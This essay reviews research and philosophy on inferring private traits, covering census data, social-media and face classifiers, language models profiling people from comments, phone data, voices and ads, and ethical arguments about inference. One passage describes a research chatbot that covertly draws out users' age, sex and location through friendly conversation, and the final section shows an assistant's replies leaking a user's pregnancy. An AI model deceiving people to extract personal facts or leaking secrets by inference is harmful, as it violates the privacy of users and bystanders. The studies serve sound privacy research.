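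In a dispute over the 2020 US census, researchers led by Christopher Kenny found that they could predict the race of North Carolina voters from their names and addresses as accurately with differentially private census data as with the older kind. They concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system was working as intended, because the predictions relied on general patterns linking names, places and ethnicity and did not expose anybody's census form. They also argued that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it changes if she moves house.

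Their argument about the census forms justifies learning a pattern, but not applying it to a named person. If an employer uses Ms Lopez's name and address to predict her ethnicity and then rejects her, the prediction is about her, even though it would have come out differently in another town. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, likewise treat learning about one person from other people's records as a possible disclosure, whereas the standard definition assumes it is not one. If Target had trained its model with differential privacy, the women on the registry would have gained some protection, but everyone else would have received the same coupons, because a shopper's score has to depend on her own purchases to be useful.

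Differential privacy therefore protects people against extraction from a data set, but it does not settle whether someone may infer a sensitive fact about them by other means.

### How reliable the predictions are

Later studies suggest that such predictions are often better than chance but far from certain. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43, accounting for about 18% of the variation. That could be enough to decide which advertisements to show someone, but it would be a poor guide to a particular person's salary. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* (2022) found only moderate power to predict problematic use of social networks. According to the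 systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, traits are much harder to infer accurately when people pose as someone else.

These studies used older methods than the language models that now infer traits from ordinary writing, so their figures show what was possible then, and newer methods may do better.

Predicting sexual orientation from faces has been more fiercely disputed. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of photographs from a dating site. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, their classifier rated the gay man as more likely to be gay in 81% of pairs, and in 91% when given five photographs of each. They thought the result fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that the classifier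 could have relied on glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angles, which differ between the groups for social reasons. John Leuner later found that a model could predict orientation better than chance even from heavily blurred photographs, which makes it harder to attribute such predictions to face shape alone.

The critics have the better explanation, or at least the simpler one, but it is little comfort to a man whom a classifier correctly outs, whether it used his jaw or his glasses. The explanation does matter for where the method would work. People choose dating photographs to attract partners, so a classifier trained on them might do badly on the passport photograph of a man who is hiding his orientation and who may have the most to lose from being outed.

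### When the inference is wrong

Even a fairly accurate system will be wrong about most of the people it flags if it is looking for something rare. When police in Wales used face recognition to look for suspects, it flagged 2,470 people, of whom 2,297 (93%) were false positives, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. The system matched faces rather than predicting traits, but the arithmetic is the same as for the shoppers.

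A wrong inference can do as much harm as a right one. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of vouchers that wrongly suggest to a family that an unmarried woman is pregnant, in a culture that does not tolerate pregnancy outside marriage. They warn that such predictions could endanger a person's freedom or even life. Holder notes that organisations use inferences in decisions about credit, insurance and jobs, although some are "flat-out wrong". If an employer quietly passes over all 135 flagged shoppers, the 95 without the trait lose as much as the 40 with it, and have less reason to suspect the cause.

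It would be strange to say that the employer extracted anything from those 95 people, since the supposed fact about them was false. Judging by fact has the same gap, because a rule against learning who is pregnant does not obviously cover wrongly believing that someone is. A use standard handles these cases better because it depends on how the employer treated these people.

A wrong inference can also lead to extraction. If an employer wrongly believes an employee is pregnant, she can correct him only by discussing something she was entitled to keep private. If she does, his guess has led her to tell him something it would have been improper for him to ask.

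Greater accuracy does not solve the problem either. With the second clue in the shopping example, the company clears about 85 of the 95 people it first flagged wrongly, but it also becomes far surer about 32 people who do have the trait and may never have wanted anyone to know.

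## Language models that infer traits from text, photos and phone data

Target and the Facebook researchers could predict a trait only after some people had disclosed it to them. Someone with a general-purpose language model needs no such disclosures, because the model has already learned from its training text which clues go with which traits. It can be used right away to infer traits from a single stranger's writing.

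### Personal traits in Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first thorough test of whether language models can infer personal traits from text. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and looked for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. They read the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recorded every trait they could infer, how sure they were and how hard it was to infer. They then gave the comments to nine language models and compared the models' guesses with their own labels, leaving out labels they were unsure of.

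OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). It matched 86.2% of the locations, even though it had to name a place rather than pick one from a list. Staab and colleagues illustrate this with an invented comment by someone who always gets stuck at a nasty junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers make most hook turns, though anyone writing that comment would have meant only to complain about traffic.

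These figures measure agreement with the researchers, since no Reddit user confirmed anything. If the researchers and the model relied on the same stereotype about who writes in a certain way, a wrong guess could still count as correct. Many of the labels were also easy. The researchers gave 311 of their 1,184 labels the lowest difficulty score and only 89 one of the two highest. They drew the comments from forums where people tend to reveal such things, so the results don't show how much an ordinary comment gives away. However, the models had only the comments, while the researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases. All nine models are now long out of date.

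The cost matters at least as much as the accuracy. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. At that price, a company could profile everyone on a forum. Even bland traits become dangerous at that scale, because a few of them, such as sex, date of birth and location, can single out about half of the US population. Someone might then trace a pseudonymous comment about depression to the person who wrote it.

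The same researchers also tested something closer to extraction, a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. Testing it on real people would have been unethical, so they had GPT-4 play the users as well, with instructions not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Simulated users may be easier or harder to draw out than real people, so the figure is only a rough guide. A chatbot like this differs morally from a program that reads old comments, because it tricks people into supplying the evidence. Someone who judges inferences by their method would condemn it even if every answer was harmless in itself.

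### Inferring a fact and repeating a memorised one

Language models can also expose people by repeating memorised training data, which is extraction. For example, a model trained on a web page with a woman's phone number may repeat the number to a stranger. In the Melbourne example, GPT-4 combined general knowledge about hook turns with what the writer had written, rather than repeating a memorised fact about the writer. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

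The two problems need different remedies. A developer can stop the model from outputting the woman's number by deleting her page before training or by training with differential privacy. Neither measure would protect the commuter, because the comment reaches the model only after training.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong problem. They used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% studied leaks of training data, and another 43.6% studied the exposure of users' chats through the companies that hold them. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring traits indirectly, and many of those concerned older techniques. A count of papers is a crude measure of neglect, since some problems need more work than others. The categories are also debatable, because attacks that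 infer a trait of someone in the training data count as training-data leaks. Still, a gap this wide probably reflects real neglect, perhaps because memorisation is easier to define and test.

Photographs raise the same issue. Mireshghallah and Li describe a craze in April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT pictures of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and it often identified the locations.

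### Five inferences from a phone

A phone holds photos, appointments and friends' names in one place, and its owner can say whether an inference is true. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) used both facts in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They recruited 465 American adults, paid them $15 each and had them install an app called Priva-See. The app asked for access to photos, contacts, the calendar, location and, on iPhones, reminders, as popular social media apps commonly do.

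The app collected much less data than it could have. It uploaded at most 10 photos, chosen because they were likely to be revealing, along with up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. It recorded the phone's current location but not its location history. Two of Meta's freely available models analysed the data. Llama 3.3 70B handled the text and location, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B handled the photos. The system then picked the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate, and showed them to the phone's owner. This took less than three minutes on average.

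The owners rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. They rated 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and the rest fell in between. About a quarter of the inferences were about location, and 17.4% were about money. Medical conditions made up 8.5%, religion 4.5%, mental health 2.6% and sexual orientation 1.4%.

Some of these were hardly inferences. The system got one person's insurance policy number from a photo of a card. It inferred that another took medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, partly from a calendar entry that read "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". In other cases it relied on little more than a base rate. It guessed correctly that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived nearby.

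Radway and colleagues compare Priva-See's accuracy with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right about people's sex and age group only 24.4% of the time. The comparison favors Priva-See because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everybody, whereas the app could choose its most confident inferences. Also, 23.9% of the app's inferences were about "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right. But Radway and colleagues are probably right to expect companies to do better than they did, since companies would have more than ten photos and three minutes to work with.

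The system inferred a pregnancy from one participant's calendar, which listed an ultrasound with a name beside it. The participant confirmed that a sister-in-law was pregnant. The sister-in-law had not installed or agreed to anything, and she may not have known that her appointment was on someone else's phone.

### Discomfort and willingness to share

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the system had overestimated, worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar might do with the mistake. When participants disliked an accurate inference, 65.3% of their explanations mentioned that the subject was sensitive or private. One with ties to addiction recovery did not want the app to expose friends who were in recovery. These reactions fit judging by fact better than judging by method,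 because the app had obtained all the data in the same way, yet people objected to some conclusions far more than others.

Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each kind of data. Comfort fell for all four kinds. For a participant with average reactions to the inferences, the odds of giving a higher comfort rating fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts, when the results of Radway and colleagues' statistical model are converted into odds. Few people had been comfortable sharing their contacts to begin with.

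Comfort fell most among people who were uncomfortable with the inferences made about them. Radway and colleagues say that accurate inferences also deepened the fall, but their estimates for photos, calendars and location are too uncertain to establish this. When asked directly, 52% of participants said they would handle permissions differently and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people had become more willing to share.

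These answers may overstate the effect. The study had no comparison group, and participants gave their second ratings soon after the first, to researchers who were plainly interested in privacy. Nobody checked which apps they later trusted. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, although the participants scored about as high on a standard measure of privacy concern as people in earlier studies.

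### Videos, voices and advertisements

People can read over a comment before they post it, but they have less control over what a video or voice recording reveals. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked several models and 60 volunteers to guess seven traits of each video's creator, and concluded that the models were "super-human".

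Their figures support a more modest claim. Given 15 frames of each video, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about the maker's occupation in 68% of the cases where it answered, compared with 30% for the volunteers. But it declined to answer for 57% of the videos, while the volunteers always guessed, so it was right for only about 29% of all the videos, no better than the volunteers. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which saw the full videos and answered more often on most traits, beat the volunteers on gender, relationship status, location and occupation but did worse on age, education and income. A snoop might still prefer Gemini, because a source that answers only when the evidence is good, and is then right two times in three, is more useful than one that always guesses and is usually wrong.

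*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22,064 voice clips, mainly from public lectures. The nine open-source models identified the speaker's gender 92.9% of the time on average, which most human listeners could probably match. They averaged far lower on the other seven traits, from 14.5% for education to 42.9% for health. Individual models did much better on some of these, and one reached 61.2% on income. Models given only a transcript did worse than random guessing, so the useful clues were in the sound rather than the words.

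Careful speakers can choose what to leave out, but they can do little about how their voice sounds, just as Muniz could do little about his slur. Telling a model not to infer personal traits helps much more for some traits than for others. With such an instruction, the average refusal rate of six models rose from 28% to almost 100% for questions about income, but stayed below 1% for questions about gender.

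Language models can also infer traits from the ads a person sees, even though the person did not create them. According to UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), Australian researchers gave language models more than 435,000 Facebook ads that 891 volunteers had seen. From the ads alone, the models inferred traits such as political preference, education and employment about as well as people did, and sometimes better. The work cost less than 1/200 as much as human analysis and was 50 times faster, and a short browsing session was enough. UNSW Media gives no accuracy figure for any single trait, so it is hard to judge how much a stream of ads reveals.

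The study works because Facebook chooses ads based on what it has already inferred about a user. Anyone who can see the ads can partly reconstruct those inferences. The researchers warn that browser extensions such as coupon finders, which need permission to read web pages, could collect ads in the background. A shopper who installs one has agreed to let it read the page, but is unlikely to think of the ads there as information about herself.

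### Rewriting and anonymising text

Removing revealing details from text can make it harder for a model to infer traits, but does not always prevent it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments they were studying through a commercial Microsoft anonymiser, which replaced the names, places, dates, ages and organisations it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the tool was meant to remove place names. How much anonymising helped depended on how hard the researchers had found each trait to infer.

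| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4's accuracy, original text | GPT-4's accuracy, anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The anonymiser helped most when people had stated the trait fairly openly. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often something a reader could look up, such as the name of a local event. It helped little when the clue was in slang or context, although the figures for the hardest level are based on very few labels. Anonymisers of this kind protect people better against direct disclosure than against inference.

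People often fail to hide a trait from a model when they rewrite text by hand. In an experiment described in *Beyond PII*, 240 Americans tried to stop a model from inferring a particular trait by rewriting short texts, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same simple instructions. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages to chatbots, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer, counting only the texts in which it detected something to remove.

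One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and a model could still identify the city. One participant hid the city by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man. In another text, the model still inferred that the writer was married after "my wife" was changed to "a family member", on the grounds that people with families often are.

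Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrases worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers chose the sample to balance successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing the methods.

The experiment also told participants which trait to hide, an advantage people normally lack. Someone writing to a chatbot about a ghost tour has no reason to think about Munich. Anyone who asks ChatGPT to remove the clues has to show it the original first, so removing them protects that person only from later readers.

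### Whether people could have known what their data would show

Before the rewriting task, participants in *Beyond PII* each read four texts and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight traits from them. Each text revealed one of the traits. Participants spotted the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They noticed 67% of the clues to location but only 21% of the clues to occupation. Only 8% caught all four traits, and 14% missed all four. Participants also worried about traits that the texts did not reveal. People who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely did.

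The texts were synthetic, and people could easily do worse at judging their own writing. A person who knows that she lives in Munich may not notice how much mentioning the palace reveals. The participants also knew they were looking for privacy risks, which people rarely think about when they type a question to a chatbot.

These results strengthen the case against treating consent to share data as consent to what others infer from it. A person who lets an app see her calendar can be expected to know that it will see her appointments but, on this evidence, not which traits a model will infer from them. The app's conclusions surprised one Priva-See participant, who still found it "easy to see" how it had reached them. An inference may look obvious afterwards even though hardly anyone would have predicted it, so a company can't use its simplicity to show that a user agreed to it.

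People's answers also depend on what the data will reveal. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about augmented reality devices that track users' eyes. Respondents were less comfortable with the tracking if it could reveal their sexual preference or identity than if it could reveal stress or alertness. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the results suggest that someone who answers a single question about sharing eye movements is unknowingly answering several about what those movements could reveal.

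Radway and colleagues propose changing the consent screen. Android does not require apps to explain why they want access to data, and although Apple does, developers mostly use the explanation to advertise the benefits. Under the proposal, every request would also describe the privacy consequences. For example, a request for location would warn that the company could probably work out where the user lives and works. Radway and colleagues would also like people to consent separately to data access and to the inference of sensitive traits from that data, and to see a preview of the inferences before deciding.

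Separate consent makes sense because it stops a company from treating permission to open a calendar as permission to look for a pregnancy in it. The warnings are less certain to work. A short warning will leave out most of what ten photos can reveal, and a complete one would be as uninformative as the broad privacy notices that people already accept without reading. The Priva-See study did not test general warnings on their own. Its participants also saw five specific claims about their own lives, and these seem more likely than the warnings to have changed their minds.

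That favours the preview, ideally one the phone produces without sending anything to a company. The preview would still show only what the phone's own model could infer that day, and the app's owner might keep the photos and run a better model next year. It would also not help the sister-in-law, whose pregnancy would appear on somebody else's screen.

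## The X-rayed safe: whether inferring a private fact wrongs a person like taking it

In a 1975 article on the right to privacy, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a man who keeps a pornographic picture locked in a wall safe. Someone outside points an X-ray device at the safe and looks at the picture without touching the lock. Most people would agree that the viewer wrongs the man, even if the viewer never tells anyone.

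Now suppose that a neighbour without an X-ray device takes facts the man has let people see, such as which magazines he buys, and enters them into a program. The program correctly predicts that the safe contains a pornographic picture. The neighbour has learned much the same thing as the viewer without looking at the safe.

Thomson thought the X-ray viewer violated a property right. Lever (2011) explains in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property* that Thomson held that owning a thing includes a right to keep others from looking at it. She believed that every apparent violation of privacy really violates a property right or a similar right over one's own body. By this reasoning the neighbour, who uses nothing that belongs to the man, does nothing wrong. Thomson also denied that anyone can violate a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him".

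The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied that looking into the safe would violate the man's privacy even if he did not own the picture, according to course notes from Pomona College. Lever makes a similar point about the writer J. D. Salinger, whose former partner Joyce Maynard published an account of their life together. The book took away some of Salinger's privacy, but he could hardly claim to own their shared history. These objections seem right, since the man with the safe would mind just as much if he had borrowed the picture. If property doesn't explain why looking was wrong, the neighbour can't escape blame just by leaving the man's property alone.

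### Comparing a prediction with a look

Munch (2021) argues in *Don't Look* that the neighbour's prediction can be morally on a par with the viewer's look if both rest on about equally strong evidence. The inferences have the form "most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G." For example, someone who believes that most pit bulls are dangerous infers that the pit bull next door probably is.

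1. Looking into the safe wrongs the man because it damages an interest that privacy protects.
2. A prediction can damage the same interest, even though it makes its conclusion only probable.
3. If the prediction is about as reliable as the X-ray image, no other difference between them necessarily makes the look worse.
4. So the prediction can violate the man's right to privacy, as the look does.

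Testing the claim that looking damages an interest requires knowing which interest. Munch leaves this open and argues that the most influential accounts all lead to the same result, though some need further assumptions. One account is that people can abuse private information. Anyone who learned about the picture could blackmail the man, and looking into the safe exposes him to that risk whatever it turns out to contain. Andrei Marmor holds that people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. James Rachels tied privacy to relationships, so that a man's bank balance is his banker's business but not his neighbour's.

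Thomson pointed out a problem with treating privacy simply as control over information. On that view, someone violates the man's privacy by buying an X-ray device, even before using it, because he can no longer control whether they look. The same would presumably apply to anyone who installed the prediction program.

An uncertain prediction can still damage these interests. A blackmailer who is 90% sure about the picture can send a threatening letter, and a colleague who is 90% sure will think of the man differently. A neighbour who predicts his bank balance gets round the same norm as one who reads his bank statement. However, the risk of abuse depends on who has the information. A discreet neighbour poses little threat with either the X-ray device or the program, so judged by that risk, the two may be alike only because both are fairly harmless.

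The claim that no other difference matters is harder to defend. The X-ray image depends on what is in the safe. If the man had thrown the picture away last week, the image would show an empty safe, but the program would still predict a picture because he would still buy those magazines. A jury would have good reason to distrust the prediction as evidence, but this doesn't help the man much if the prediction is right, because he objects to being found out rather than to his neighbour's careless use of statistics.

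The neighbour learns only that the picture exists, while the viewer also sees it. Most people would much rather have a stranger deduce that they are in the shower than watch them there. The comparison therefore works better for learning facts than for seeing things.

Finally, the viewer gets past a lock, whereas the neighbour reasons from things the man let people see. If the damaged interest fully explains the wrong, this difference in method doesn't matter. But anyone who judges by method will reply that the method is part of the wrong. The comparison alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether a man who lets people see his magazines also lets them draw conclusions from what they see.

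### What a person gives up by making a fact public

Thomson held that the owner of a picture waives his right in each of five cases, the last two unintentionally. He might invite a visitor to look, make her look, or not mind whether she does. He might also leave the picture where she would have trouble avoiding it, or where nobody could be expected to know that it belonged to anyone.

Thomson did not discuss inference here, but Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that her logic would cover anything others infer from the picture. By that logic, a man who let people see an old school photograph would also give up any claim over what they infer from it about his school, his friends and how happy he was.

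Rumbold and Wilson reject this because they think people can waive a right only on purpose. Carelessness may make some duties impossible to fulfil, but it leaves the others in place. If the couple next door have a row with the windows open, their neighbour can't help hearing it. But he can avoid listening for the details, which Rumbold and Wilson call "wilful deafness", and he can keep what he hears to himself. They also describe a homeowner who gives a neighbour a key to the garden to water the flowers. The key also gives him access to the swimming pool, but it doesn't entitle him to swim.

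Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To encourage people to donate DNA for research, she posts her genetic code online under her name, unaware that a specialist could detect the disorder in it. Brian, a researcher, detects it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Annabel waived her right over the code by publishing it deliberately. But she did not intend to reveal the disorder, and they hold that nobody waives a right by accident. They conclude that she still has a right over that fact and that Brian violates it.

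The duty covers only information that someone has reason to think a person wants to keep private. Brian has such a reason because people generally don't want strangers to know their medical history. He could freely announce Annabel's eye colour, or that she has 23 pairs of chromosomes, because nobody would expect her to mind. By the same rule, the pregnant worker's manager infringes her privacy if he suspects she is keeping a pregnancy quiet and tries to confirm it from her lunches.

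An infringement can still be justified. Someone who works out that his sister has lost her job may be right to tell the family if they can help her. Rumbold and Wilson therefore seem to judge one real case too quickly. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, without telling the people who had written them. Samaritans said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Following an outcry, it took the app down permanently nine days after the launch.

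Rumbold and Wilson count this kind of analysis as a violation, although they would let researchers look for signs of flu in tweets, since flu carries no stigma. But if a sister's need for support can outweigh her privacy, a risk of suicide might outweigh a person's privacy too. That would depend on whether the alerts helped anyone, which Rumbold and Wilson do not discuss.

The rule works best for people whose wishes are common. Rumbold and Wilson imagine an Orthodox Jewish woman in an English village whose neighbour circulates a photograph of her with her hair down. If the neighbour has no idea she regards this as private, the woman seems to have no complaint. They answer that people should consider whether someone might belong to a minority with different norms, but the neighbour may not know there is anything to consider.

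Their premise that nobody waives a right by accident is also open to doubt. On some accounts, consent is an act of communication, so people can give it without meaning to. A host who says "help yourself", thinking only of the biscuits, may have no grounds for complaint when a guest takes the last of the cake. Lever's discussion of open windows suggests a compromise. Many people would agree with Thomson that a couple who argue beside an open window have no right that passers-by not listen. But leaving a French window open doesn't give anyone permission to come in and read the couple's books. What counts as waiving a right depends partly on how important the right is, and people need to be able to air their rooms without giving up control of their homes. On this view, Annabel might carelessly give up a claim over some trivial fact in her DNA but not over her diagnosis.

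### The case for being free to infer

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite rule, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. For example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Smith doesn't know that people need dialysis only when their kidneys don't work properly. Tom has read this in a textbook, so he infers that Smith has a kidney problem. It would be bizarre to say that Tom has violated Smith's rights, even if Smith would rather he didn't know.

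Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of property, under which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just one by just steps. Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and about kidneys from a book, so it is hard to see which step could have wronged Smith. Inferring is also a kind of thinking, and many philosophers hold that a man with racist thoughts violates nobody's rights until he acts on them. It would be odd to be stricter about a thought about someone's kidneys. And Smith does not own the fact that his kidneys are failing. Thomson denied that people have a right to keep others from knowing any fact, much as Justice Alito denied that people own the facts about their own movements.

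The strongest objection is that a duty not to infer would be absurdly hard to obey. Suppose Tim knows that people who own a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His neighbour Jones keeps his politics private but loves to talk about his truck. If Tim knows he won't be able to help drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drives home and put his fingers in his ears when Jones describes the engine. If Tim were too poor a reasoner to draw it, he might have to avoid taking a logic course. Rumbold and Wilson excuse people from duties they cannot fulfil, but Mainz points out that this doesn't excuse Tim, who can foresee the inference and avoid it.

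On this view, any wrong lies in what people do with their conclusions. Mainz accepts that Facebook may act wrongly if it predicts someone's politics from those of her friends and then manipulates her vote, but denies that the prediction alone violates her privacy. Some laws take a similar approach. The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others’ secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026) describes a Maryland ban, due to start on 1 October 2026, on food retailers using personal data to charge customers different prices. Thomson was even more permissive. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* quotes her as writing that acquaintances who swap very personal gossip violate no right, as long as they violated no right in learning it and are not breaking a confidence.

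### Noticing and setting out to discover

The argument from just steps assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because the inference is itself one of the steps. If Tom's inference is innocent, that must be partly because of something about the inference itself. Hearing about the dialysis honestly isn't enough, just as the neighbour's coming by the garden key honestly doesn't make every use of it innocent.

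The dialysis example is persuasive largely because Tom did nothing to find out. Smith told him one fact and he couldn't help inferring another. Rumbold and Wilson agree that such cases are innocent. In their example, a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a cordon bleu chef, then serves a coq au vin that shows anyone who tastes it that the claim is false. They are stricter about Sherlock Holmes, who meets Annabel at a party and thinks over her stories until he deduces her disorder. On their account, Holmes infringes her privacy as soon as he makes any effort to work it out. Mainz finds this very strange, since Holmes has only been thinking.

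Holmes is a hard case, but an inference often takes more than thought. In another version of the truck example, Tim decides to find out how Jones votes, so he collects large databases, trains a model on them and queries it about Jones. Mainz regards this as innocent too, but freedom of thought can't be the reason, because the computer makes the inference. Tim deliberately took several steps that he could easily have avoided, to learn something Jones was keeping from him. Many people would find this more objectionable than guessing from the truck in the driveway, even if they hesitated to say it violated Jones's rights.

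Lever quotes the philosopher Stanley Benn on a similar difference between happening to be seen and being watched closely, even in public. In a later paper, Munch argues that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. This would explain how the US National Security Agency could violate people's privacy by collecting their data, even if nobody examined most of it. By the same reasoning, Tim might wrong Jones by investigating him, even if the model gave no useful answer.

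The distinction also answers the objection that a duty not to infer would be too demanding. A duty not to notice things would be nearly impossible to keep, since Tim can hardly avoid noticing when Jones comes home, but people can easily keep a duty not to investigate by doing nothing. Munch also argues that people sometimes have a more ambitious duty to suspend judgement about others' private affairs. He accepts that this requires some direct control over beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether people have it. An objection to Tim's model doesn't depend on that duty, though an objection to Holmes's deductions might.

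Mainz concedes in a footnote that if Tom had asked Smith about his dialysis because he knew what the answer would reveal, and knew that Smith did not, he might have obtained the information by deception. In that case, the freedom to infer would not apply. The same would presumably be true of the chatbot that made friendly conversation to learn users' locations. But if it is wrong to ask Smith a question in order to infer his secret, searching his old messages for the same purpose seems at least questionable. Tom would deceive nobody by searching them, but he would still be exploiting Smith's ignorance of what they revealed.

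Setting out to discover something is not always wrong. A doctor does it with the patient's permission, and a detective may have a good enough reason to do it without the suspect's. Motives can also change. Someone who happens to notice a colleague's new diet may start checking her calendar, and it may be hard to say when noticing became prying. Tim's databases and model are clearer evidence of intent than anything Holmes did at the party.

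The original example counts against the claim that only use or disclosure does harm, since the X-ray viewer wrongs the man without telling anyone what was in the safe. Mainz can reply that the viewer obtained the information illegitimately, but that would mean someone can wrong a person before using or disclosing anything. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a man who doesn't care whether strangers know that he was adopted, but wants to keep it from someone he loves. If she works it out, he has lost what he was trying to protect, even if she never mentions it.

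### Whether AI can infer everything from everything

The comparison with the X-ray device applies only to predictions that are about as accurate as looking. Some people believe that AI can make such predictions about almost anything. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe this as the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". They use "privacy nihilism" to mean the conclusion that the law should therefore give up on categories such as health data, since ordinary data would reveal the same things.

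Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that many impressive inferences rest on what they call conceptual overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Conceptual overfitting means forcing a complicated idea to fit data that represent it poorly or have little to do with it. Developers can do this when they collect data, decide what counts as a correct answer, or evaluate the model.

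One of the systems Engelmann and Nissenbaum list scores job applicants' employability from video interviews. Suppose its developers train it on recruiters' ratings of past applicants, and it then predicts the recruiters' ratings well on interviews the developers had set aside. This shows that the system can imitate recruiters, but not that a face on a video reveals how well someone would do the job, because the developers took their correct answers from the recruiters for both training and testing. By contrast, Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins, drew on a mature scientific understanding of proteins.

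This is a good reply to the claim that categories of data are useless. If an employability score mostly reflects recruiters' tastes, the company that sells it has not uncovered a hidden fact about the applicant. It is more like someone who guesses what is in the safe than someone who looks. Its success in selling the score is therefore no reason to stop protecting health data. The company may still treat the applicant unfairly, but her complaint would be that it judged her on poor evidence, not that it learned her secret.

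The argument is much weaker against strong inferences. Annabel's disorder, Smith's kidney failure and the pregnancy inferred from a calendar entry for an ultrasound are definite facts, and the evidence bears on them. A few inferences like these are enough to get around a rule that protects health data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inferences weaken any regulation that relies on categories of data. They would keep the categories but also consider who shares the information and for what purpose, as in contextual integrity.

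A more capable model cannot make up for a target that its developers have defined badly, but it may well get better at working out definite facts, such as a pregnancy or a home address. The comparison with the X-ray device would then apply to more of its predictions.

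## AI assistants whose messages let others infer a secret

Suppose the pregnant worker has an AI assistant that answers routine messages for her and remembers her antenatal appointments. A colleague organising a team dinner asks whether she can come. The assistant accepts and requests fully cooked food, pasteurised cheese and a non-alcoholic drink. It doesn't mention her pregnancy, but the colleague can easily work it out.

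Target and the Reddit researchers pieced together clues that people had left behind. Here, the assistant knows the secret with the worker's permission and supplies the clues itself. Stating that she was pregnant would have been direct leakage. Its menu requests are inferential leakage because they let a reader work out the secret without stating it.

### How InferPriv measures a leak

Most privacy tests for assistants check for direct leakage. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for indirect leakage, where an assistant's message lets others infer a secret. They wrote 10 synthetic personas, each with 27 remembered facts about topics such as work, hobbies and diet. They then added three records to a persona's memory that pointed to one of 10 sensitive attributes: six health conditions, two religions and two kinds of money trouble. The assistant then answered one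 of 10 routine messages, mostly about lodging, transport or meals. After they excluded implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, 950 instances remained.

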